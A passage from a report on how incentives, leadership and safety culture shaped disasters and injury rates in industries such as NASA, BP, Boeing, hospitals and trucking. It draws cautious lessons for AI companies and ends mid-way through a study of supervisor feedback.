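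Better use of the data might have settled the argument. The managers on the call compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

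### How deviance became normal

The commission's account suggests that managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with the same assumption, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents changed her mind. She examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. A launch constraint, for instance, called for an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked the commission, was on the charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA assumed that an experimental vehicle would always carry some risk.

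Vaughan concluded that the accident was due to mistake and not misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance: people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal. At NASA it followed a sequence of five steps, which the events after a flight in February 1984 illustrate:

1. Signal: engineers took the boosters apart and found two burned O-rings.
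2. Official notice: Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem.
3. Review: engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed.
4. Acceptance: managers approved the next flight, noting that some erosion was possible.
5. Launch: the shuttle flew in April and came back safely.

Engineers then treated the safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. When the next damaged ring came back, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed no damage. Each step was small and supported by calculations. The engineers who opposed the last launch had helped to prepare the earlier assessments.

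A safety check added to the problem. Before each flight, technicians forced air into the joints to test whether the rings sealed. The air could blow holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. After the first increase in test pressure, the share of flights with damage to the joints at the boosters' nozzles rose from 12% to 56%, and after the second it rose to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because it gave them proof that the rings could seal.

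Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. First, engineers and managers both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. A booster manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, while a burned O-ring had no serious economic consequences. Second, details were lost as information passed up the hierarchy. Early in 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the danger of cold was reduced to a single chart for the top review, and the chart left out temperature.

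Diane Vaughan's criticism of the Rogers Commission is partly convincing. Fifteen working engineers took part in the conference call before the Challenger launch, and the commission heard only the seven who had opposed launching. Her argument that "catastrophe" was a routine technical category in Boisjoly's memo is less convincing, because it does not explain why he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear". Boisjoly complained that her account made the engineers "sound like puppets".

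The disagreement affects what a company should do after an accident. Replacing or punishing managers might help if they gambled, but if they were following workplace norms, their successors will probably do the same. Vaughan warned in her 1996 book that NASA was again under the financial strain that had preceded Challenger. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings. This supports her prediction, but the report is not independent confirmation because she had been asked to join the investigation.

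### Texas City: a good record on the wrong measure

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers that BP had allowed near the unit.

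At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Former secretary of state James Baker led the panel, and its members included Nancy Leveson. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control. BP had greatly improved personal safety. In a passage quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken its declining injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

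The mistake is easy to make because major explosions are rare. A refinery with a 2% chance of one each year is more likely than not to go thirty years without any. During that time its injury figures can improve every year while its pipes corrode. Weeks before the Texas City explosion, though, consultants hired by the refinery's manager reported that many workers feared a disaster.

Financial pressure discouraged acting on such warnings. BP's senior managers had demanded large cuts in the refinery's costs, and its bonus plan gave cost targets much more weight than safety, which it measured by the injury rate. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the safety bonus could draw effort away from other safety work, because it rewarded preventing falls but not replacing old equipment.

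The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found failings at every level of BP. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* summarises its recommendations, which included appointing a board member with expertise in process safety, improving incident reporting and developing new indicators of safety performance. An AI company could make BP's mistake by counting offensive chatbot answers, which are frequent and easy to count, and treating a fall in their number as evidence that the model would not help someone build a weapon.

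### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a single sensor gave a false reading, and a program called MCAS responded as its designers had specified, by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing had argued to regulators that the system was already working well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues point out that the version in the MAX differed in important ways and that nobody told the pilots. They say business pressure suppressed many safety activities.

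In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives published findings that traced that pressure to particular decisions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the program switched on by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing paid some of its employees to check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a role in which they were supposed to protect the public interest. Some of them knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

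After the crashes, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder for managers to interfere, but the experts thought managers could still retaliate against its members through decisions about pay and layoffs. Boeing has since tied more of its executives' pay to safety.

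The incentives differed in the three cases. Thiokol feared displeasing its main customer, BP's bonuses rewarded the wrong measure of safety, and Boeing stood to lose money if it admitted that pilots needed more training. In all three, the people who best understood the danger lacked the power to stop the work.

### What AI researchers take from these cases

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from disasters like these and argue that the AI industry is repeating the same mistakes:

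| Lesson | Earlier cases | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives outweigh caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush erodes safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies cite an "AI race" and release products in quick succession |
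| Staff suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters in place of governance |
| Blame moves to operators | Uber's self-driving car crash in 2018 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame for the system's errors |

Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can suppress bad news without anyone hiding a document. When the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company could do the same by raising the threshold for a dangerous capability after a model had crossed it. The parallels in the last column of the table are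 plausible, but Kroll and colleagues do not measure how common these practices are in AI companies.

They also warn that engineers tend to think of culture as a simple remedy that a company can install, like an operating system. A culture can permit a junior engineer to object, but whether the objection stops anything depends on whether the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss when somebody raises a serious concern. If it has not, it will argue the point again each time.

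Experiments on group decisions found that a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. At Thiokol, the engineers' dissent was sincere and they were free to speak, but they had no vote. An AI company that hires sceptics without giving them any say over a launch should therefore expect little from them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational failure as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, competition between developers and AI systems that escape control. Citing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger, it warns that a company with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model, let someone steal it or suppress its employees' concerns. It recommends internal and external audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.

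Kroll and colleagues reject this larger framing. They consider disasters caused by hypothetical future AI speculative, and they think talk of existential risk draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Their objection has some force against researchers who treat AI as so new that older safety methods do not apply, but less against Hendrycks and colleagues, who rely on those older accidents themselves. Both papers recommend that companies protect dissent and check their own work, and a company could follow this advice without deciding which harms it fears most.

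Several layers of defence protect well if they fail independently. If each of two seals fails independently once in 100 uses, both will fail together once in 10,000. But Challenger's two O-rings could fail for the same reasons. The opening of the joint that strained the first could also disable the second, and cold stiffened both. In such a case the second seal adds little protection. The safety science that Kroll and colleagues draw on therefore moved away from treating failures as random. A model and the filter that screens its answers may have a similar problem if one prompt can make both fail.

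### What the investigations leave out

Governments order these inquiries after disasters, so organisations that worked under the same pressure without an accident do not receive the same scrutiny. If nine in ten comparable organisations worked under heavy schedule pressure, and that pressure had no effect on accidents, there would still be a 73% chance that three accident inquiries would all find it.

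On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers looked only at flights with O-ring damage and missed the effect of cold. Somebody who studies only organisations that have had accidents may likewise miss a real cause, or blame a feature that organisations without accidents share.

The inquiries contain some evidence for comparison. Baker's panel found serious deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale in 2005. The deficiencies may well have raised the risk everywhere, but they don't by themselves explain why that refinery exploded. At NASA, more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the booster joints. Schedule pressure also did not always determine NASA's decisions. The agency had already postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the engineers who opposed the launch had once obtained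 a two-month delay over another booster problem.

Defenders of case studies reply that such studies can show how an accident came about, which accident statistics cannot. A statistician would record one loss in 25 shuttle flights, while the documents show which engineer wrote a warning, who received it and which manager decided not to pass it on. Major disasters are also so rare that researchers would have to wait decades to have enough to compare.

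Vaughan chose NASA as an example of organisational misconduct but abandoned that explanation when the documents contradicted it. She then compared NASA with other organisations and found that some of her earlier theory still applied, including the effects of competition, scarce money and weak oversight.

This reply justifies using the cases to learn how incentives can keep a warning from being acted on, but an AI company cannot use it to estimate how often that happens or how much harm a change in incentives would prevent. For that, researchers would also need to study projects in which managers overruled engineers' objections and nothing went wrong, and governments rarely appoint commissions to investigate those.

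## Do changes in incentives change safety outcomes? Studies from other industries

Accident inquiries lack a comparison group. Researchers can sometimes get one from a natural experiment, in which a rule change or chance timing lets them compare similar groups as if they had been assigned at random. Such studies cover hospitals, trucking firms, factories and mines. Depending on the study, the incentives applied to companies, managers or workers, and rewarded less harm, less reported harm, or safer ways of working.

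### Fining hospitals for infections

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older people, used to pay hospitals extra when patients developed certain complications in hospital, so a hospital could earn more from an infection it should have prevented. In October 2008 Medicare stopped these payments for a list of conditions. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether infections then fell. The study followed 398 hospitals and health systems from 2006 to early 2011 and compared two infections on the list, both caused by catheters, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which was not on the list.

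All three infections had been declining for years before the rule, so comparing rates before and after it would have overstated its effect. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for that trend, bloodstream infections after the rule were 1.00 times the expected rate, urinary infections 1.03 times and pneumonia 0.99 times. None of these ratios differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. Hospitals with many Medicare patients did no better than hospitals with few.

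One reason may be that the rule cost hospitals little. A seriously ill patient usually has some other complication that raises the payment anyway.

By contrast, a study summarised in the trade magazine OR Manager found that, among nearly 868,000 Medicare patients, some of the listed conditions became less common after 2008, and the decline was greater in hospitals that depended more on Medicare. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues used infection counts that hospitals had reported to a national surveillance system, while the other study used discharge records. Hospitals have less reason to code an infection on a discharge record if doing so earns them nothing.

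In October 2014 Medicare introduced a stronger incentive, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which takes 1% of Medicare payments from the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. The penalties total more than $300 million a year. Hospitals just inside the worst quarter hardly differ from those just outside it, so researchers compared the two groups as a natural experiment, using records of 15.5 million patients at 3,238 hospitals. They estimated that the penalty led to 0.16 fewer acquired conditions per 1,000 patient episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more. Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 per 1,000, so the penalty may have reduced acquired conditions by up to a fifth or increased them slightly. Neither acquired conditions nor deaths within 30 days changed significantly.

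This design tests what a hospital does after it has paid the penalty. It cannot test whether the threat of a penalty made every hospital more careful, because the hospitals just outside the worst quarter faced the same threat. Some evidence suggests that it did. *Changes in hospital-acquired conditions, mortality after HACRP* (Mathias, 2021) reports on a University of Michigan study of nearly 8.9 million surgical patients. The rate of hospital-acquired conditions started at 13.39 per 1,000 discharges, fell after Congress passed the health-care reform that created the penalty, and fell again after Medicare announced the details, but deaths within 30 days did not fall.

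The newest test, Gai's *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (2025), compared infections after two operations that count towards the penalty with infections after several kinds of operation that don't. None of the eight main comparisons showed an effect. Gai calls the work exploratory because the main analysis covers only the first year of penalties and uses billing codes that match infection surveillance poorly. Under one alternative definition of an infection, the programme appeared to prevent between 5 and 8 infections per 1,000 colon operations, but Gai distrusts that definition because it omits several codes that other researchers count. The question remains open, since Gai also cites a 2024 study of 2,896 hospitals that found significant reductions.

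The penalty's design would weaken it even if managers cared a great deal about the money. Medicare always penalises a quarter of hospitals, so just as many would lose 1% if every hospital halved its infections. Medicare has also revised its scoring repeatedly. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) examined these revisions using discharge records from 14 states. According to Gai, it found that recalibrated scores affected the penalties more than changes in hospitals' performance did. A manager who cannot predict whether better care will avoid the fine has little reason to pay for better care.

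### Paying workers for a clean record

Factories often give the incentive to workers instead. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied these schemes because safety inspectors use injury records to decide which workplaces to visit, and a bonus might distort the records. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of scheme. A rate-based scheme might pay each worker $100 if nobody reports an injury all year, while a behaviour-based scheme might give a gift card to a worker who points out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14% had behaviour-based ones.

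The multitask model predicts that rate-based schemes will cause some workers to hide injuries. Of the 26 studies GAO reviewed, only two tested whether a scheme affected reporting. Both found no effect, but they are weak evidence against the prediction. One concerned behaviour-based rewards, which give nobody a reason to hide an injury. The other, the only one to test the prediction, asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and GAO pointed out that memories and perceptions may differ from actual reporting.

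The gap exists partly because researchers seldom get access to workers' medical records, so they cannot identify people who were hurt but didn't report it. Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed believed that rate-based schemes discourage reporting, especially when an injury is minor, the reward is large, or a whole team loses its bonus over one person's accident.

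Comparing minor and severe injuries can indirectly show whether workers are hiding injuries, because a sprained wrist is much easier to hide than an amputated finger. If minor injuries disappear from the records while severe ones continue at the same rate, workers are probably hiding them. If severe injuries fall too, the workplace has probably become safer. GAO describes a study by Morantz and Mas, who found evidence that post-accident drug tests at a large retail chain discouraged employees from reporting relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide.

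It is almost as uncertain whether the schemes prevent injuries. Hinze (2002), the only researcher in GAO's review to study the two kinds' effects on injury rates separately, found that behaviour-based schemes reduced injuries and rate-based schemes did not. Two other studies found fewer injuries but did not separate the two kinds, and in one the improvement was short-lived. GAO warned that all six studies of incentive schemes covered particular trades or regions and did not support general conclusions.

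Customers can unintentionally spread rate-based schemes, the weaker kind, which pay workers for low injury numbers. Some companies ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before they sign a contract. Among contract manufacturers whose customers had asked, 38% ran rate-based schemes, compared with 13% of the others. Size may explain part of this gap, because large manufacturers have such schemes far more often and may also have more demanding customers. But a supplier that could lose a contract over its injury rate has a reason to want a low one, and paying workers for low numbers costs less than rebuilding a production line.

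### Paying drivers more

Neither kind of scheme changes a worker's basic pay, which can matter more. Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States earn a fixed amount per mile, so they earn more by driving faster and longer. At one company, driving became safer after the rate per mile rose, the opposite of what a simple reading of the multitask model predicts.

On 25 February 1997 a large trucking firm raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39.1%. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, analysed the firm's crashes, controlling for the drivers' earlier experience and what they learned on the job. Drivers who worked under both pay scales had fewer crashes under the higher one. Fewer drivers also left, but this reduced crashes only because the firm kept more of its older, experienced drivers.

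*The Economics of Long Work Hours* (Belzer, 2023) identifies the firm as J.B. Hunt, which had been replacing 96% of its drivers a year. It reports the size of the effects without confidence intervals. Drivers who started on 10% higher pay were 34% less likely to crash, while a 10% raise for a driver already employed was associated with a 6% lower chance of crashing. If these rates held over the whole 39% raise, existing drivers would have had roughly a fifth fewer crashes and newly hired drivers about three quarters fewer. This crude extrapolation suggests that higher pay reduced crashes mostly by changing who drove the trucks.

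When J.B. Hunt raised pay, it also closed its training schools and began recruiting experienced drivers, so nobody can say how much of the fall in crashes the raise alone would have produced. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) warns more generally that experienced drivers with good records can command higher pay, so safe driving and high wages would go together even if pay had no influence on how anybody drove.

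A higher rate per mile might still make an individual driver more careful, for two reasons. A driver with an unusually good job has more to lose by crashing, and he may stop earlier in the week, once he has earned what he needs. From a survey of 233 drivers, Belzer estimated that they worked 69 hours a week at the average rate of 28.6 cents a mile and would work about 65 hours at 37 cents, the rate J.B. Hunt introduced. The legal limit was 60. The National Academies committee noted that researchers have had trouble showing convincingly where drivers begin to prefer rest to income. In an experiment that paid bicycle couriers 25% more per trip for four weeks, only some cut their effort after reaching a certain income for the day.

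Studies of many firms agree with the J.B. Hunt case, though they show only correlations. In *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, Ryley and Belzer found fewer crashes at carriers in areas where drivers earn well compared with local households. Ryley, Conner and Belzer later studied more than 40,000 carriers. BGSU's summary of that study, *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*, reports that the link between pay and safety weakens when jobs are scarce or carriers' costs rise. Drivers may already be afraid of losing their jobs when work is scarce, so extra pay makes less difference.

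J.B. Hunt gained financially from raising drivers' pay by more than a third. According to Belzer, the better-paid experienced drivers covered 16% more miles a month, and the company earned a 285% return on employing them, compared with a 25% loss on the cheaper beginners. Some safety spending therefore pays for itself, but J.B. Hunt learned this only after the raise.

### Pressure from investors

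Managers of listed companies have an incentive to meet financial analysts' quarterly profit forecasts, because falling even slightly short can sharply reduce the share price. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), in which the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel summarise their own study, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

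Companies that only just meet their earnings forecasts have often strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched forecasts with injury records from individual shops and factories, giving 35,350 yearly observations on 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or narrowly beat its forecast than when it missed or comfortably beat it. The companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts had also increased their employees' workloads and made unusual cuts in spending that managers can postpone.

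The study was observational, so some other difference between companies may explain part of the gap. But the relation was weaker where workers had unions and where an employer's insurance premiums rose more steeply with its injury claims, which makes the incentive explanation more likely. In such places, a manager who cut corners could expect to face consequences for some of the injuries.

The injury figures also come from the employers' own logs. If managers under pressure discouraged reporting, the true increase in injuries was larger than 5% to 15%.

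Analysts may also help safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that managers discussed safety more often on earnings calls with more analysts present. The effect was stronger where unions were weak and where the analysts worked nearby. This is compatible with the forecast study, since a manager can be pushed to save money on maintenance by an analyst's forecast, while the analyst's visits and questions make it harder to hide the result.

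### Tying executives' pay to safety

Directors could respond to investor pressure by tying part of the chief executive's bonus to safety. Bradley and colleagues found that companies covered by more analysts did this more often. The same companies also invested more in safety and had better safety culture ratings, so comparing injury rates at companies with and without such a clause would not isolate the clause's effect. A company may add the clause because it already takes safety seriously, or because it has just had an accident and wants to appear to take safety seriously.

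The clause also has every weakness of the safety measure it uses. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed eleven people. In a filing to shareholders a year later, the company described 2010 as its best year for safety, because its rates of recorded and potentially severe incidents had been low. The safety part of its executives' bonuses depended on those rates. BP had made the same mistake of judging safety by incident rates at its Texas City refinery.

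In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Boeing then rewrote the annual bonus plan for its commercial aircraft division, which covers ordinary employees as well as executives. Financial results had decided three quarters of the bonus, and under the new plan safety and quality decide 60%. The plan rewards safety more and financial results less, as the theory recommends when extra safety effort is hard to measure.

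Nobody can yet say whether Boeing's new bonus prevents accidents, because large passenger aircraft crash so rarely that several years without one would prove little. Boeing did report a steep rise in the number of safety concerns that employees submitted through its internal channel, but the rise began in the first two months of 2024, before the company announced the bonus. The accident and the work stoppages that followed are therefore the more likely cause. More reports could also mean either more defects or more willingness to report them.

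In the month of the accident, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025. The cap removed much of the reward for rushing production. If quality has improved since, the bonus, the cap and the additional inspections may all have contributed, and a single company's record isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Inspectors and bad publicity

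The clearest evidence that an outside incentive reduces harm comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some high-risk employers for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (roughly 8% to 51%). The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales (Levine, 2012, testimony to a committee of Congress).

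These numbers come from insurance claims for injured workers, so they can be used for the check on hiding described above. If employers had responded by suppressing reports, minor injuries would have disappeared from the claims first, and the average cost of the rest would have risen. Instead it fell by about a fifth, because 91% of the injuries remained but only 74% of the cost. The intervals are wide, so this only suggests that injuries were actually prevented.

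An inspector can visit only a few workplaces, and each visit mostly affects the one inspected, whereas publicity also affects others. From 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release whenever its proposed fines at a workplace passed a cut-off, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cut-off. After a press release, other employers nearby complied much better with the rules and had fewer injuries, although nobody had inspected them. The American Economic Association's summary reports 73% fewer violations within about three miles. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

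This is a very large effect for a page of text, but employers improved only where they had to fear union action. Johnson concluded that they were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, who might demand higher wages, organise or leave. A press release about a distant danger to strangers might therefore have much less effect.

Publication also worked in mining, even though the information was already public. A 2010 law required American mine owners listed on the stock market to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the mine regulator already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the mines of listed owners with other mines. Injuries and citations for violations both fell by more than a tenth. Output per hour also fell slightly,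 so the improvement seems to have cost the owners some money. The drop in citations is the stronger evidence, because government inspectors write them and a mine manager cannot simply leave them out.

### Why some incentives reduced harm

| Change | Who bore it | What it rewarded or punished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare stops paying for infections | Hospital | Outcome, as the hospital coded it | No measurable change in surveillance data, some decline in discharge records |
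| Medicare takes 1% from the worst quarter | Hospital | Outcome, by rank | Conflicting studies, no fall in deaths |
| Bonus for few reported injuries | Workers | Reported count | No fall in injuries in the one separate test, effect on reporting barely tested |
| Bonus for safe behaviour | Workers | Practice | Fewer injuries in one study, otherwise unclear |
| Higher pay per mile | Drivers | Miles driven and keeping the job | Fewer crashes, alongside new hiring rules |
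| Earnings forecasts | Managers | Short-term profit | 5–15% more injuries |
| Random inspections | Employer | Practice | About 9% fewer injuries |
| Press releases | Other employers nearby | Practice | 73% fewer violations, fewer injuries |
| Safety records in financial reports | Mine owners | Outcome and practice, partly as inspectors recorded them | More than a tenth fewer injuries and citations |

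The results fit better with who recorded the harm than with how much money was at stake. Medicare's penalty takes more than $300 million a year from hospitals without a clear effect, while OSHA's press releases worked and cost the agency almost nothing. Where the organisation or its workers recorded the harm and were paid according to that record, the studies found either no effect or one that depended on the data. Where inspectors, insurers or the police would notice the harm whether or not the company wanted them to, people had to change what they did. The earnings study also fits this pattern, because auditors check profit figures and managers responded strongly to them.

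It also mattered whether people could act on the incentive they faced. An employer can repair a guard rail once an inspector has identified the rule it breaks. A hospital in Medicare's worst quarter learns that its score is poor, but must work out the remedy itself, and the score depends partly on how sick and how poor its patients are. Inspections and behaviour-based bonuses target practices, which people control, while the Medicare rules target results, which they control only in part. The drawback of targeting practices is that an employer may follow every rule and still leave a danger that no rule covers.

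Unions were a factor in three of the studies, even though these used different data and addressed different questions. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were present, press releases worked only where employers feared unions, and analysts mattered more where unions were weak. Workers know about hazards before any outsider does, and an employer has a reason to act on what they know if they can also penalise the company for those hazards. Otherwise, some other group has to take their place.

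Another possible explanation for the weak results is that the studies had too few cases to detect small effects. The confidence interval around the Medicare penalty's effect shows how hard it is to distinguish this from an incentive that changed nothing. If injuries happen independently, a researcher comparing two equal groups needs about 1,850 expected injuries in the group without the incentive to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall in the other. Detecting a 50% fall with the same probability takes about 46.

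### What carries over to AI companies

Some harm from AI systems is common enough to study in this way. Companies that run customer-service chatbots could count wrong refunds, and banks could count payments that an AI agent sent to the wrong person. For these harms, an AI company can learn directly from factories and hospitals, and base bonuses on figures from the customer's bank or an insurer instead of the product team's own log. An insurer that raises the premium after each claim would also recreate one of the conditions under which earnings pressure did less damage.

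Catastrophes are rare, which makes them hard to measure and also weakens bonuses for avoiding them. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $100,000 in every year without a catastrophe, and that careful work would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. The careful work raises her expected bonus by only $500. A careless manager would still collect the full bonus in 99 years out of 100 on average, and the company would go on believing that the scheme worked. To give managers a strong reason to be careful, the company would have to offer an impossibly large bonus or reward something that happens more often.

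That leaves practices, such as finishing the planned tests, reporting a near miss, or fixing a flaw within a set time. The inspection studies found that rewarding or punishing practices can reduce harm. But OSHA had learned from decades of accidents which practices prevent falls and burns. Nobody has comparable knowledge about which practices stop a capable model from helping an attacker, so an AI company could follow a full set of rules and be rewarded for tests and safeguards that do little to reduce harm.

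It is harder to say whether the role of unions has a parallel in AI. An AI company's staff are rarely in a union and are not usually the people its products hurt, and a user in another country has no influence over them. But experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them some of the power that made employers near a shamed factory so careful. If publicity about a company's safety failures made it harder to recruit, the effect could be strong. This is a guess by analogy, and it depends on researchers caring enough about the failures to leave.

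A listed AI company will also face quarterly forecasts, which were associated with more injuries in other industries. Any cuts would most likely fall on spending that managers can postpone, as Caskey and Ozel observed, and for an AI company this includes red-teaming, monitoring and the staff who answer complaints. The directors could protect these budgets in advance, or reduce the share of the bonus that depends on financial results, as Boeing did. Both steps are easier to take before the first disappointing quarter.

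It will be hard to establish by these methods whether any of this works at the largest AI developers, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Medicare's cut-off gave researchers thousands of hospitals to compare. The methods are more promising for studying the many thousands of businesses that put those models into products. A regulator could inspect some of these businesses at random, as California did, and compare their later insurance claims and complaints with those of the businesses it did not inspect.

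## Do leadership and training change safety outcomes? Studies from other industries

Besides incentives, the argument about organisations depends on what leaders do and what staff learn. Leadership and training are easier to test by experiment than pay, because some companies have let researchers choose at random which supervisors get coaching, but few would let them do the same with pay rises. Most of these experiments measured behaviour, and few counted injuries or deaths.

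### Supervisors who talk about safety

A worker who doesn't wear his earplugs is more comfortable immediately, and on almost any day nothing bad happens to him, so he is usually rewarded for carelessness. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, argued that a supervisor can reverse this incentive by noticing how people work and commenting on it, because praise and criticism are also immediate. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the supervisor's attention acts as a safety bonus that costs the company very little.

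Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested whether feedback to supervisors improved safety in a metal-processing plant. Interviewers asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and the supervisors of 18 groups learned each week how often safety had come up. Their own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority. The share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries in these groups fell significantly, workers used earplugs more, and safety climate scores improved. These measures did not change in 18 comparison groups whose supervisors received no feedback.

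Minor injuries are easy to hide, but the feedback was about conversations, so supervisors did not look better for having fewer injuries on record. Workers therefore had less reason to stay silent than they would under a bonus for a clean record. Earplug use is harder to hide, since anyone walking past can see it.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method in three more plants. At an oil refinery, the share of conversations about safety in the refining section rose from about 35% to 70%, and unsafe behaviour there fell from about 20% of observations to almost none. The observers checked whether workers grounded electrical equipment and used spark-free tools, so this measure covered fire risks that BP's injury rate at Texas City had missed. Unsafe behaviour also fell from 16% to almost none at a food plant whose new majority owner had already pushed hard for safety.

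The third plant, which made cheese and yoghurt, improved less. Safety came up in 15% of conversations at first and nearly 50% by the end, but unsafe behaviour fell only to around 30%. Workers were most reluctant to stop jamming doors open, because closing one meant stopping the forklift twice. Managers there had put less pressure on supervisors than in the other plants, and had also asked them to improve quality.

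These three plants had no comparison groups, and observers visited twice a week throughout. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) therefore used a randomised trial at a company that builds large metal structures. The researchers split 26 supervisors into two groups of 13. Students phoned workers in every team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their last conversation. One group of supervisors saw their results in two private sessions six weeks apart and set themselves goals. The other group saw no results until the end.

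| Measure | Teams whose supervisor got feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workload, as workers felt it (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers described it (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
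| Outside safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

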